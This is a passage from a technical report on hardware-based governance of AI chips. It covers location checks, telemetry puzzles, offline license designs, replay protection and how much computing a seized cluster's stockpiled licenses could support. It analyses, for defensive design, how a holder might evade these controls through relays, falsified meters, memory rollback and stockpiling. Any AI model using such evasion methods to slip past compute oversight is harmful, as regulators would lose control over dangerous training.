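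Suppose honest replies take between 3 and 8 milliseconds, and the verifier accepts anything up to 8. A relay that adds 5 milliseconds to the fastest reply will pass. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the distance that a relay can hide as

*d* = *v* × (*T* − *T*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

where *v* is the speed of light in fiber, about 200 km per millisecond, *T* is the slowest reply that the verifier accepts and *T*ₘᵢₙ is the fastest honest one. Each millisecond of slack hides about 100 km, so the relay in the example could hide 500 km.

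Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU and using a low-delay 5G service. A licensed carrier, not the chip's owner, would run the base station at each approved site, and the verifier would check the carrier's records to confirm which station the chip used. In simulation, this cut the slack to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every reply only once the relay was 2,000 km long.

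A shorter relay would pass some checks and fail others, so the verifier also counts failures. An honest chip fails about 1 check in 1,000, and the verifier flags any chip that fails 9 or more of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in any given 1,000 checks. The verifier would almost certainly catch a relay that failed only 2% of its checks.

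These results come from a simulated cell with a single device and no other traffic. The simulation didn't include the check against the carrier's records, and no existing AI chip has the radio. A government that wanted to cheat might also be able to pressure the carrier.

Better timing can't detect a decoy with a copied key, because the decoy is where it appears to be. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead. In their test, a GPU's processing units all try to add to a shared counter at once, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip. Before sale, the verifier records each chip's results for many starting numbers, or seeds. It later asks the chip for the result of a recorded seed that it hasn't asked about before.

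Across 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time. This is promising, but the sample is tiny, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive aging, transport and changes in temperature, or that a holder can't simulate them. Each run is also slow, at about 2.9 seconds, so a holder who made it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Registering a new seed for every day of a chip's five-year life, with eight recorded runs per seed as in the test, would occupy the chip for almost 12 hours.

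### False use

A holder can lie about the work a chip does even if the chip has the right identity, firmware and location. The verifier then relies on the chip's meters and assumes that forbidden work looks different from permitted work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a holder might falsify the meters, add irrelevant calculations to disguise AI training, or divide a large job among several data centers so that no one sees the total. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing independent sources, such as network traffic, operation counts and power use, because the holder would have to falsify all of them consistently.

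In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried to measure GPU use without trusting either the GPU or the server that controls it (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*). A challenger sends the GPU a fresh puzzle, checks the answer and times the response, because a busy chip is slow to do anything else.

The first of four tests makes the GPU search for a number whose hash falls below a target, which takes many parallel attempts and a lot of memory. The second is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up. The third uses large matrix multiplications, the main computation in AI models. In the fourth, the challenger fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on that data and a new nonce. If the holder has moved the data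 out to make room for a model, the answer arrives late.

The timings did reveal when a GPU was doing other work. On the T4, an older Nvidia GPU, the search puzzle took longer when a language model was running, and a 9 GB model slowed it more than a 2 GB one. On the H100, larger models slowed the matrix puzzle more. The memory test gave the clearest signal. With 60 GB of random data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit in the GPU's memory alongside the data, so the delay revealed it.

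The three computing puzzles use power continuously and compete with legitimate work. The memory test hardly slows the chip, but it takes up most of an H100's memory, which an honest customer has paid for and may need.

Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for suspicion and give no rates of false alarms or missed violations. Without those, a regulator can't tell how many honest operators the tests would wrongly flag. The tests also don't show whether a busy chip is doing permitted or forbidden work, or identify the individual chip. The study's hardware fingerprint only distinguishes one GPU model from another, so a holder could use a spare GPU of the same model to solve the puzzles.

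They also need a live connection. If a courier carried the puzzles and answers to and from an air-gapped site, the verifier could not detect a difference of 350 milliseconds, and a correct answer would show only that some machine had solved the puzzle.

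## How a license expires on a chip with no network connection

The obvious way to stop a distant chip is to send it a signed shutdown order. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a device of this kind for GPUs. A trusted monitor outside the system sends a 64-byte encrypted message, and a hardware module then disables or slows the GPU. The thesis deals with AI software that might get around safeguards running on the same machine, so the building's operators presumably want the order to arrive.

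A hostile holder controls every wire into the building, so it can unplug the network cable or filter out a shutdown order, and a chip that never receives the order keeps running. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that an expiring license is the only reliable kind of remote off switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes the same argument about chips in unknown places that have no internet connection and sit behind shielding. The paper compares its design to a deadman's switch, which stops a train if the driver lets go, because the chip stops unless it has recent permission to run.

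A holder who blocks a license ends up with a locked chip, whereas blocking a stop order would keep the chip working. The drawback is that a cut cable or a fault on the licensor's side can also stop an honest customer's work. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or to send the next license by satellite or on a physical storage device.

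The claim that only expiry works seems right if "expiry" includes any rule that requires the chip to receive regular confirmation from outside. Petrie and colleagues describe one such rule, under which a chip goes into a restricted mode unless it can confirm that it is near a trusted landmark. If the landmark's operator can tell which chip sent a request, it can shut that chip down by not responding, which has the same effect as refusing to sign a license.

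### A license that firmware checks

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out the simplest version. It adds the license check to the chip's firmware and needs no new hardware, provided that the chip already has secure boot, rollback protection and some permanent memory that the holder can't easily alter. The license is a small signed file with three entries:

license = (allowance, device ID, license number)

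In the paper's sample license, the allowance is 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip's clock is a circuit that ticks at a steady rate and keeps the chip's operations in step, and one cycle is one tick. At 1.7 billion ticks a second (1.7 GHz), a realistic speed for a data center GPU, the license lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

or about a week of continuous running.

When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a license in permanent memory and checks four things:

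- The signature matches the licensor's public key.
- The device ID matches the chip's own, so that the holder can't use one license on thousands of chips.
- The allowance is a sensible number, and not, for example, a negative one.
- The license number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.

If the license passes, the chip records the license number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If there isn't one, the chip reports an error and stays halted until it receives one.

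The manufacturer signs the firmware file, which contains the licensor's public key. If a holder replaced that key with its own, the manufacturer's signature would no longer be valid and the chip would not start. The manufacturer's signing key is as sensitive as the licensor's, because anyone who had it could validly sign firmware that has no license check.

The scheme suits an air-gapped site fairly well. The operator reads the chips' device IDs, sends them to the licensor by email or through a web page, and carries the signed files back in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses hardware controls as an alternative to restricting access to AI models, also describes renewing licenses by physical delivery. The licensor can sign several licenses at once so that the exchange doesn't have to happen every week, but the holder could then save them up.

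Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they approximate running time, which is a simple basis for regulation. But they are a crude measure of useful work, since an idle chip whose clock keeps ticking uses up its license as fast as one training a model. A holder could make a one-week license last two weeks by halving the clock speed, but the chip would do about the same total work on a job limited by its arithmetic speed.

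### Thousands of checks on one chip

With firmware licensing, an attacker has to defeat only one check. *Embedded Off-Switches*, a later paper by the same author, proposes spreading licensing across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each with its own meter and its own hardwired copy of the licensor's public key.

Each block also does a small job that the chip can't work without. In the paper's simplest example, the block routes data around the chip, sending it left if the first digit of the data's address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block with no allowance left stops doing its job. Since a few faulty parts are enough to spoil a large computation, the holder needs licenses for essentially all the blocks.

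To renew its license, each block on the chip generates a random nonce. The chip collects the nonces and passes them to its owner, who sends them to the licensor. The licensor signs each nonce, and the signatures are the new licenses. A block accepts a license only if the signature is valid for the nonce it generated. It then adds a set amount to its allowance and subtracts one for each operation it lets through. The allowance is always zero when the power comes on.

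This meter counts operations, so an idle chip doesn't use up its license. But the blocks in the busiest parts of the chip would run out first, so in practice they would determine how long the chip could run.

The blocks would take up little of the chip. Nearly all of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates in an existing compact design. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which the paper rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add

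10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5%. This is strictly a share of the transistors. The share of the area would be larger if the blocks were less tightly packed than the rest of the chip, but even at twice the size they would take up only 1%. Fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout, without slowing down the parts around them, would probably be a bigger problem for the chip's designers than the space.

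Each renewal also requires the chip to send out its nonces, which take up about 10 kilobytes according to the paper. Each nonce has 128 bits, or 16 bytes, so that figure fits a chip with around 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal, and a cluster of 10,000 such chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes and need 100 million signatures. Computers can easily handle both, but the outgoing data may worry the operators of a secret or air-gapped site. Nonces and encrypted data both look random, so a guard who inspected the outgoing files could not tell whether someone had hidden stolen data among the nonces.

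*Embedded Off-Switches* also recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that one advance in code-breaking doesn't unlock all of them. One kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives the licensor a copy. To renew, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the license must contain the correct bits for those positions. Each license reveals up to 50 bits of the secret. After about 100 licenses, the paper's estimate for five years of monthly renewals and a limited number of restarts, the holder could know half the secret. Daily renewals would use up the secret far too quickly.

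### Expiring firmware and reduced performance

FlexHEG puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world. An early FlexHEG memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) described certified firmware that would check the chip's compliance with multilaterally agreed rules, which could include a licensing scheme. The 2025 version adds a built-in expiry date. The guarantee processor must install a firmware update regularly, for example every three months, or it blocks the AI chip. An update can also change the interval.

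The main purpose of these updates is to keep the rules and security fixes current. Since an operator might simply decline to install an update it disliked, Petrie and Aarne connect updates to licenses. Each license specifies the oldest firmware version that the chip may run, and the guarantee processor lets the chip work only if

time since the last license ≤ license term, and

firmware version ≥ minimum version in the license

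If someone finds a flaw in version 7, the licensor can require version 8 in the next round of licenses. Operators who want to keep their chips running then have to install the fix. But the requirement takes effect only at renewal, so an operator with a three-month license could keep the flawed version for up to three months. A holder who has stopped asking for licenses would never have to install the fix.

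RAND's 2024 working paper, which introduced the term "offline licensing", describes a more general scheme. As the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) summarizes it, each license would allow a set amount of processing, after which the chip would need a new license from its maker or from a third party such as the US government. O'Gara and colleagues list the quantities that RAND suggests metering, and the choice of quantity affects which users the license restricts. A limit on arithmetic operations would restrict almost any AI work, while a limit on data passing between chips would mainly restrict jobs spread over many chips, so a researcher using a single chip might hardly notice it.

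O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that shut down or run at reduced capacity when their license expires, with a lock that can restrict a single function, such as memory transfers. The computing power a holder keeps in reduced mode depends on the size of the cluster. At 1% of normal performance, 10,000 expired chips could do about as much as 100 working ones. At 20%, they would match 2,000, which is still a substantial data center.

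Petrie and colleagues see a political reason to let a chip keep some capability after its license expires. They compare a permanent minimum to a bill of rights because it limits the power of whoever signs the licenses. Chips with expired licenses might still run approved AI models, or do any kind of work in clusters too small to be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne point out two difficulties. A high minimum makes the license much less effective, while a very low one hardly protects the owner. The minimum is also hard to correct, because an operator content with it has no need to install updates, so a loophole could stay open for as long as the chip lasts.

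The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Where the check happens | What the license limits | What happens at expiry | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The AI chip's own firmware | Clock cycles (10¹⁵ in the sample license) | The chip halts | None, if the chip has suitable secure memory |
| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Operations that each block lets through | The blocks stop doing jobs that the chip depends on | A redesigned AI chip |
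| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor in a sealed case | Time or clock cycles since the last license or update | The processor blocks the chip, or allows only a basic set of uses | The processor and the case |
| RAND's offline licensing | A meter and lock on the chip | A set amount of processing | The chip shuts down or slows down | Limits added to the chip's existing counters |

### Keeping count without outside help

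A chip's existing performance counters are poor meters for a license because the holder can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues say that a secure meter should reset only under permitted conditions, such as the arrival of a new license. The holder also supplies the chip's electricity and may be able to interfere with its clock signal. Petrie therefore suggests taking several readings and comparing them. If one clock shows a week of running and another shows two days, the chip should discard the rest of its license. The penalty has to be automatic because an isolated chip cannot report the discrepancy to anyone. An honest operator with a faulty clock would therefore lose a valid license too.

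A usage meter, however accurate, doesn't track the date. If the licensor issues a week's worth of clock cycles in March and the holder turns the chip off, the license is still good for a week of use in December. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an operator could leave chips unused to save up running time, and suggest requiring usage reports, but a holder who has broken off contact won't send any. A license with a calendar expiry date expires whether or not anyone uses the chip.

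To enforce an expiry date offline, the chip needs a real-time clock, which keeps running when the main power is off. The owner of an ordinary computer can set its clock to any date, but this chip needs one that its owner can't reset, slow down or cut off from power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that corrects itself for changes in temperature and pressure, and a battery inside the protective case that lasts through shipping, storage and restarts. A larger battery could also sit outside the case. If someone removed it, the smaller one inside would allow enough time for ordinary maintenance before the chip treated the loss as tampering.

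A clock's normal inaccuracy would hardly matter, since a clock that lost two seconds a day would be about an hour slow after five years. Deliberate tampering is more serious, because a holder who could run the clock at half speed would turn a one-month license into a two-month one. With a cycle meter, slowing the clock also slows the chip's computing, as long as the meter and the computing circuits use the same clock signal.

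A license can have a deadline for activation, an end date, or both. O'Gara and colleagues describe licenses with an activation deadline, which prevents the holder from saving them for later. But if the holder activates a week's license just before the deadline, the chip can still run for another week, or longer if its meter pauses while it is idle. To stop all work by a fixed day, the license needs an end date as well, and the chip has to keep checking it. A license could also include both a date and a number of cycles, and expire when either limit is reached. This would restrict heavy use in the short term without letting unused time last forever.

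A chip with no clock could roughly estimate the date from its licenses. A license dated June 1 shows that it is at least June 1, and the chip can store the latest date it has seen and never replace it with an earlier one. But if no more licenses arrive, the chip's estimate stays at June 1. Similarly, a nonce shows that the licensor signed the license after the chip generated the nonce, but not how long ago it was signed.

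### Used licenses

A license is a file, so the holder can make unlimited copies. Every copy has a valid signature, so the chip needs a way to detect a license it has already used.

In Petrie's firmware design, the chip stores the highest license number it has accepted. A chip that has used license 41 will accept 42 but refuse 41 and everything below it. The weak point is the memory that stores the number. A holder who can write to that memory can restore its contents from before the chip used license 41, and the chip will then accept the license again. Having the chip sign the record doesn't help, because the old record also has a genuine signature. The holder is replaying old data to the chip, much as someone might replay an old attestation report to a verifier, which would reject the report by checking its nonce.

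One solution is memory that can change in only one direction. An eFuse is a microscopic link in the chip that represents 0 while intact and permanently represents 1 once the chip burns it out. Chips already use eFuses for rollback protection, and Petrie proposes using spare ones to count licenses. If the chip burns one fuse for each license, 41 burned fuses mean it has used 41 licenses.

Burning one fuse per license is a wasteful way to count, since 100 fuses can only count to 100, while 100 ordinary bits can represent a 30-digit number. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. Running for five years on licenses of 6.8 days would take about 270. With only 100 fuses, each license would have to last at least 18 days, and with 50, more than a month. A shortage of fuses would therefore lead the licensor to issue longer licenses, which would let a holder run the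 chip for longer after disconnecting. Once a chip had burned its last fuse, it could not record another license and would have to refuse all new ones.

A new chip could include enough antifuses to count its licenses. An antifuse starts out disconnected and becomes permanently connected when the chip writes to it. *Embedded Off-Switches* describes a version of the security block that uses one per license. Daily licenses for five years would take about 1,800, so the paper allows 2,000 per block. The block combines the count with its own identity number to make a nonce that never repeats, so it doesn't need a random number generator. But writing to an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and the paper warns that an attacker might be able to cut off that voltage. If the count failed to go up, the next nonce would be the same as the last, and the old license would work again.

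Random nonces avoid the need for permanent memory. A block makes up a new number for each renewal, and an old license is useless because it contains the signature for a different number. The method would fail only if a nonce happened to repeat. *Embedded Off-Switches* considers a million chips that receive two licenses per block each day for five years. With 10,000 blocks per chip, that comes to about 3.65 × 10¹³ licenses, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of the old ones is

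3.65 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

(The paper's footnote says 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total matches 10,000.) This assumes that the numbers are random. An attacker might try to bias the generator to repeat the same few numbers, so the paper suggests combining several independent sources of randomness in each block to make that harder.

Petrie's firmware design could also use nonces if a chip had no suitable memory. The chip would generate a random request each time it started, and the owner would have to get it signed before the chip would compute, so the licensor could no longer issue a batch of licenses in advance. A design based on license numbers or dates only needs incoming messages, whereas a nonce has to leave the site before the license can come back. Petrie and Aarne note that an air-gapped site could receive licenses based on numbers or dates through a data diode, which lets data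 through in one direction only, so that renewals would not create a way for secrets to get out.

### Losing power

With both firmware licensing and security blocks, a chip loses the unused part of its license when it loses power. If restarts happen at random times, each one wastes about half a license on average, or roughly three and a half days of a 6.8-day license. With firmware licensing, an honest operator doesn't lose computing time, because the chip can immediately start the next license in its memory. But the operator uses up licenses faster, and the chip burns fuses faster if it uses them for counting. Such a chip, restarted daily, would use 100 fuses in 100 days, even if each license lasted a month.

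A restart is more disruptive with security blocks, because every allowance goes back to zero and every block needs a license for a new nonce. On a connected site, software could handle this in the background. If an air-gapped site used couriers who took a day in each direction, the chips would sit idle for two days after every restart. A site that restarted every 30 days would lose about 6% of its running time.

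This same weakness could help the licensor after a seizure. Suppose the three countries' shared cluster uses security blocks, and the host seizes it with three weeks left on its licenses. If the power fails the next day, the whole cluster locks, and the host can't unlock it without its partners' signatures. Data centers have batteries and generators to prevent such failures, but any chip that had to be turned off and on again to clear a fault would also stay locked. If the cluster used firmware licensing, the host would lose only the license in use, and any spare licenses in the chips' memory would still work.

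Designers could avoid this waste by saving the meter's reading, but that is hard to do safely. At 1.7 GHz the count changes 1.7 billion times a second. Flash memory, the usual permanent storage, is far too slow to record each change and wears out with repeated writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, or some 44,000 times in five years, and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more when the power fails. They warn that an attacker might time a power cut to interrupt the saving. One protection is to round up the amount used at every start. If the chip saved its count hourly and counted a full hour as used at each restart, a holder would gain nothing by cutting the power after 59 minutes. The saved count would still need memory that the holder couldn't restore to an earlier state. Because of these complications, throwing away the remainder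 may be the better choice for a first version.

### What engineers have built

As far as public sources show, none of the four designs has been built. Petrie estimated in 2024 that rough firmware would take three months to develop and a more robust version six, and that existing chips could have it within a year. Petrie compared the task to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some of its gaming GPUs in 2021, and thought licensing would probably be simpler because the chip doesn't need to recognize what kind of work it is doing. More than two years later, no chipmaker has announced such firmware for an AI chip. The estimate was rough because Petrie had to rely on public documents, which suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features but don't show how much secure memory it has left for recording licenses.

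Security blocks would take years because they have to be designed into the chip from the start. Compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers already exist separately, but no one has publicly reported putting thousands of them on an accelerator and testing whether they interfere with its normal work.

FlexHEG has a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. These measurements could provide evidence of what the chip is doing, but the prototype does not lock the chip. Petrie and Aarne outline a development program that would cost $10 million to $100 million. They allow 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and 2 to 10 to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to data center chips. Deployment might follow in two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily, but would take longer if chipmakers had to build them in. Another unsolved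 problem, according to Ansari, is how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

Commercial precedents are better evidence that hardware can be licensed than that the lock would withstand a determined attack. CNAS (2024) notes that companies already use hardware licenses in some settings, and O'Gara and colleagues give the now discontinued Intel On Demand as an example. A customer who didn't pay Intel for the extra functions still had a working processor, and had much less reason to attack the lock than a government with a seized cluster would have.

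Petrie hoped that firmware licensing could come first and that chips with stronger hardware would later accept the same licenses. This would work if the hardware also used license numbers. But each security block needs a signature on its own new nonce, so a licensor switching to security blocks would have to change the license format and how it delivers renewals, though it could keep its rules for deciding who gets them.

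Nvidia would have to cooperate for its chips to have any of these locks, and it opposes building kill switches into hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that these switches create single points of failure and undermine cybersecurity. The Center for Data Innovation classes offline licensing as a kill switch, and Petrie and colleagues write that requiring a license for all use of a chip is in effect a remote off switch. The label matters more when the license term is short. A licensor who signs a new license each day can stop a customer's chips within a day, which is close to having a kill switch. With a three-month term, a customer who gets into a dispute with the licensor just after a renewal has most of that time to appeal or find other chips.

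## Stockpiled licenses and the length of the license term

When the licensor stops signing, a chip can keep running for as long as the licenses its holder already has. This remaining time, the stockpile, is the rest of the license in use plus every unused license that the chip will still accept. If all licenses have the same term,

*S* = *r* + *n* × *L*

where *S* is the stockpile, *r* is the time left on the current license, *n* is the number of unused licenses and *L* is the license term. Suppose the three countries sign 30-day licenses and the host seizes the cluster ten days after a renewal. With no spare licenses, *S* is 20 days. If the partners had sent two extra licenses per chip to save trouble, it would be 80 days.

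### What a holder can save

Licenses that count clock cycles are the easiest to save, because they have no expiry date and Petrie recommends storing several in the chip's memory so that work doesn't stop whenever one runs out. A holder who received a license every week but ran the chips only every other week would have 26 unused licenses per chip after a year, or about six months of running time. Saving them adds no computing overall, but it moves six months of work to a time when the licensor would refuse permission.

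A holder can't make licenses with an end date last longer by leaving chips idle. If the licensor signs the January, February and March licenses together, *S* is the number of days until the end of March, whether or not the chips are used.

A holder can't stockpile licenses that depend on nonces, because nobody can sign a nonce that the chip hasn't generated yet. But the holder may still be able to build up a large allowance. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each valid license adds to a security block's allowance, with no stated maximum. A holder could load a license, request another immediately, and repeat this until the allowance covered months of work. The licensor could limit each chip to one license a week, but the allowance would still accumulate in a chip left on and idle, because the blocks count operations rather than time. A maximum built into each block would close this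 gap.

FlexHEG's timer measures the time since the last license was loaded, so a holder gains nothing by loading two licenses in a row. But the holder could save the second license and load it when the first had almost run out, unless the license also had an end date.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, describes a license with a computing budget and a start and end date. If such a license were valid for 30 days and its budget covered 20 days of continuous running, the holder could get at most 20 days of computing from it, and none after day 30. The paper also describes a ceiling, set in the hardware, that no license can exceed, which would limit the damage if the licensor signed a far too large budget by mistake.

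### Proof that the old license is gone

To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that each chip prove by remote attestation that it has used its old licenses before the licensor issues more. This would stop a holder from building up a stockpile by running chips every other week, because a chip with unused licenses wouldn't get new ones. Petrie rates this kind of attestation as medium importance, below secure boot and rollback protection.

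A holder who obeys the rules until the day of the seizure passes all these checks. Suppose the three countries adopt the remedy and allow each chip one spare 30-day license. The host runs the cluster normally and reports truthfully for two years. On the day it sends the partners' staff home, each chip has the rest of its current license and a spare, so *S* is between 30 and 60 days. The host can get close to 60 by acting just after new licenses are delivered. The remedy stops a holder from saving more license time than the licensor intended, but the licensor still has to decide how much to allow.

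Petrie's firmware makes this ceiling easy to reach. The chip records a license number when it opens the license, before using any of the allowance, so a report that license 41 is "used" may come from a chip with almost all of it left. If the licensor replies at once with license 42, the chip then has nearly two full terms. The licensor could avoid this by also asking for the meter reading and waiting until it was low before sending license 42.

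The remedy also relies on accurate reports. A holder who had extracted a chip's attestation key could forge reports that it had used licenses it was actually saving, which could give it more running time after a break.

### How much computing the stockpile holds

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Petrie and Aarne give the chip's peak speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, the peak is about half that. Chips also spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that a large training job achieves 40% of the peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster can do

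100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day

That comes to about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days and 3 × 10²⁶ in 90.

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is the largest listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. The cluster would need 145 days to match it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026, which would take the cluster just over a year. A 30-day stockpile would therefore cover about a fifth of Grok 4's training and 8% of a run of the size estimated for 2026. A 90-day stockpile would cover 62% of the first and 24% of the second.

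These figures depend heavily on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s. A site of that size could repeat Grok 4's training in 21 days and complete a 2026-scale training run in 54 days, so a holder who seized it along with a 60-day stockpile of licenses could train a frontier model from scratch.

A host can also start training before it seizes the cluster. If it begins a 145-day run under valid licenses and seizes the cluster on day 115, it needs only another 30 days to finish. A licensor that can't see what the chips are computing won't know that a run is nearly done, so it can't assume that a stockpile shorter than a training run is harmless.

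Some proposed limits are much lower than the frontier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for pausing large training runs worldwide and mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach that in 2.9 days at full speed. To keep one full set of licenses below the ceiling, each chip's license could allow at most 10²⁰ operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would measure licenses in operations, which makes such a limit simple to write. A license measured in clock cycles would need an assumption about how much work the chip does per cycle.

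The value of a stockpile also changes over time. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so 10²⁶ operations is a shrinking share of the largest run. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. A fixed stockpile could therefore train a better model each year, but that model would be further behind the frontier.

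With FlexHEG, the rules in a licensed chip's firmware would still apply after a seizure. Petrie and Aarne sketch a rule that stops any job at 10²⁶ operations and keeps the chips from using outside data until three months after it arrives. The host could reach 10²⁶ operations in a month, but would then have to wait three months to load the half-trained model back in and continue. By then a three-month license would have run out. If the rule worked, it would limit what the host could train with a long stockpile of licenses, but it wouldn't stop the host from using a model it already had.

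The holder may also own chips that never needed a license, and these would keep running after the stockpiled licenses ran out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that a significant share of the world's computing will remain outside any hardware scheme for a long transition period, because existing chips will keep working.

### Running a trained model

A holder who already has a trained model needs far fewer chips to run it than it took to train it. According to an analyst's estimate in Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, each copy of a model with 500 billion parameters needs about ten H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. At that rate, 100,000 chips could run 10,000 copies and handle 300,000 to 600,000 requests at once.

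Estimates for a real company, OpenAI, suggest a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to serving roughly a billion users. That is more than 1,000 users per chip, so 100,000 chips could serve over 100 million people. This figure is rough, since people use models in very different ways. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says such estimates are highly uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know the average size of the models in use. It also predicts that AI agents' long inputs will particularly strain capacity, so a holder running agents might serve far fewer users.

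Even so, a government that wanted a model for intelligence analysis or cyberattacks might need only 100 copies, which would occupy 1,000 H200s. Suppose it has seized 100,000 of them, each with one unopened 30-day license that counts clock cycles. Together they hold 3 million chip-days of running time. Each license works on only one chip, so the holder can't put them all on the same machines. But it can run 1,000 chips until their licenses are used up, turn on the next 1,000, and continue in this way for

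3,000,000 / 1,000 = 3,000 days

or more than eight years. The same stockpile would last a month if every chip were training.

Rationing is harder with security blocks because their allowance returns to zero when they lose power. The holder would have to keep all 100,000 chips on, most of them idle, and pay for the electricity. Even without a power failure, faults in individual chips would gradually reduce the stockpile. If 0.1% of the chips needed a restart each day, about 9% would be locked after 90 days.

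The holder gains nothing by rationing use if the licenses have an end date. All 100,000 chips would stop on day 30, however little the holder had used them. An end date therefore matters more than a small usage budget to a licensor worried about the use of existing models.

### Short terms and outages

Issuing shorter licenses reduces *S*, but honest customers also need a stockpile to keep their chips running during an outage, when no new licenses arrive. For them to survive an outage of *D* days at any time, the licensor must ensure that every chip always has at least *D* days of running time left. A holder who turns hostile will then have at least *D* days as well.

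The licensor can still reduce what a chip holds beyond *D*. If it tops up each chip every *R* days, *S* varies between *D* and *D* + *R*. For example, if the licensor wants to protect customers against a week's outage and tops up every 30 days, a hostile holder could have as many as 37 days left. Daily top-ups would reduce that to no more than eight days and still give honest customers their week. The simplest way to do this is to send each chip a new license every day with an end date about a week away. The exchange can be automatic at a connected site, so the main burden on the licensor is producing more signatures.

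Without such a reserve, even a brief outage stops some chips. A one-day outage would stop about 3% of chips if they had 30-day licenses that expired on different days, and all of them if they had one-day licenses. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million, and a licensor that served a whole country could accidentally stop far more chips than that. An attacker could also cause an outage deliberately. *Embedded Off-Switches* considers the case where someone destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A longer reserve would give the licensor more time to recover the keys.

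Hardware can also rule out frequent renewals. A chip with only 100 fuses for counting licenses needs terms that average at least 18.3 days to last five years. A holder with one spare license could then run the chips for up to 37 days, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations on the 100,000-chip cluster. Because restarts use fuses too, a licensor might choose 30-day terms, which need about 60 fuses and leave 40 for restarts.

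Different kinds of security blocks can have different license terms. Blocks that rely on a stored list of secret bits would need a new license every month, but if other blocks on the same chip needed daily licenses, the chip would stop when the daily licenses ran out. The monthly blocks would determine *S* only if the holder had found a way to defeat the daily ones.

License terms in the literature range from one day to three months. The table shows how many renewals each would require over five years and how much the 100,000-chip cluster could compute during one full term.

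| License term | Where it appears | Renewals in five years | Operations in one term | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | *Embedded Off-Switches*, for blocks that count licenses with antifuses | about 1,800 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
| 6.8 days | Petrie's sample license, at 1.7 GHz | about 270 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| 1 month | Aarne and Petrie, for the first FlexHEG firmware | about 60 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 21% |
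| 3 months | Petrie and colleagues, as an example for FlexHEG updates | about 20 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 62% |

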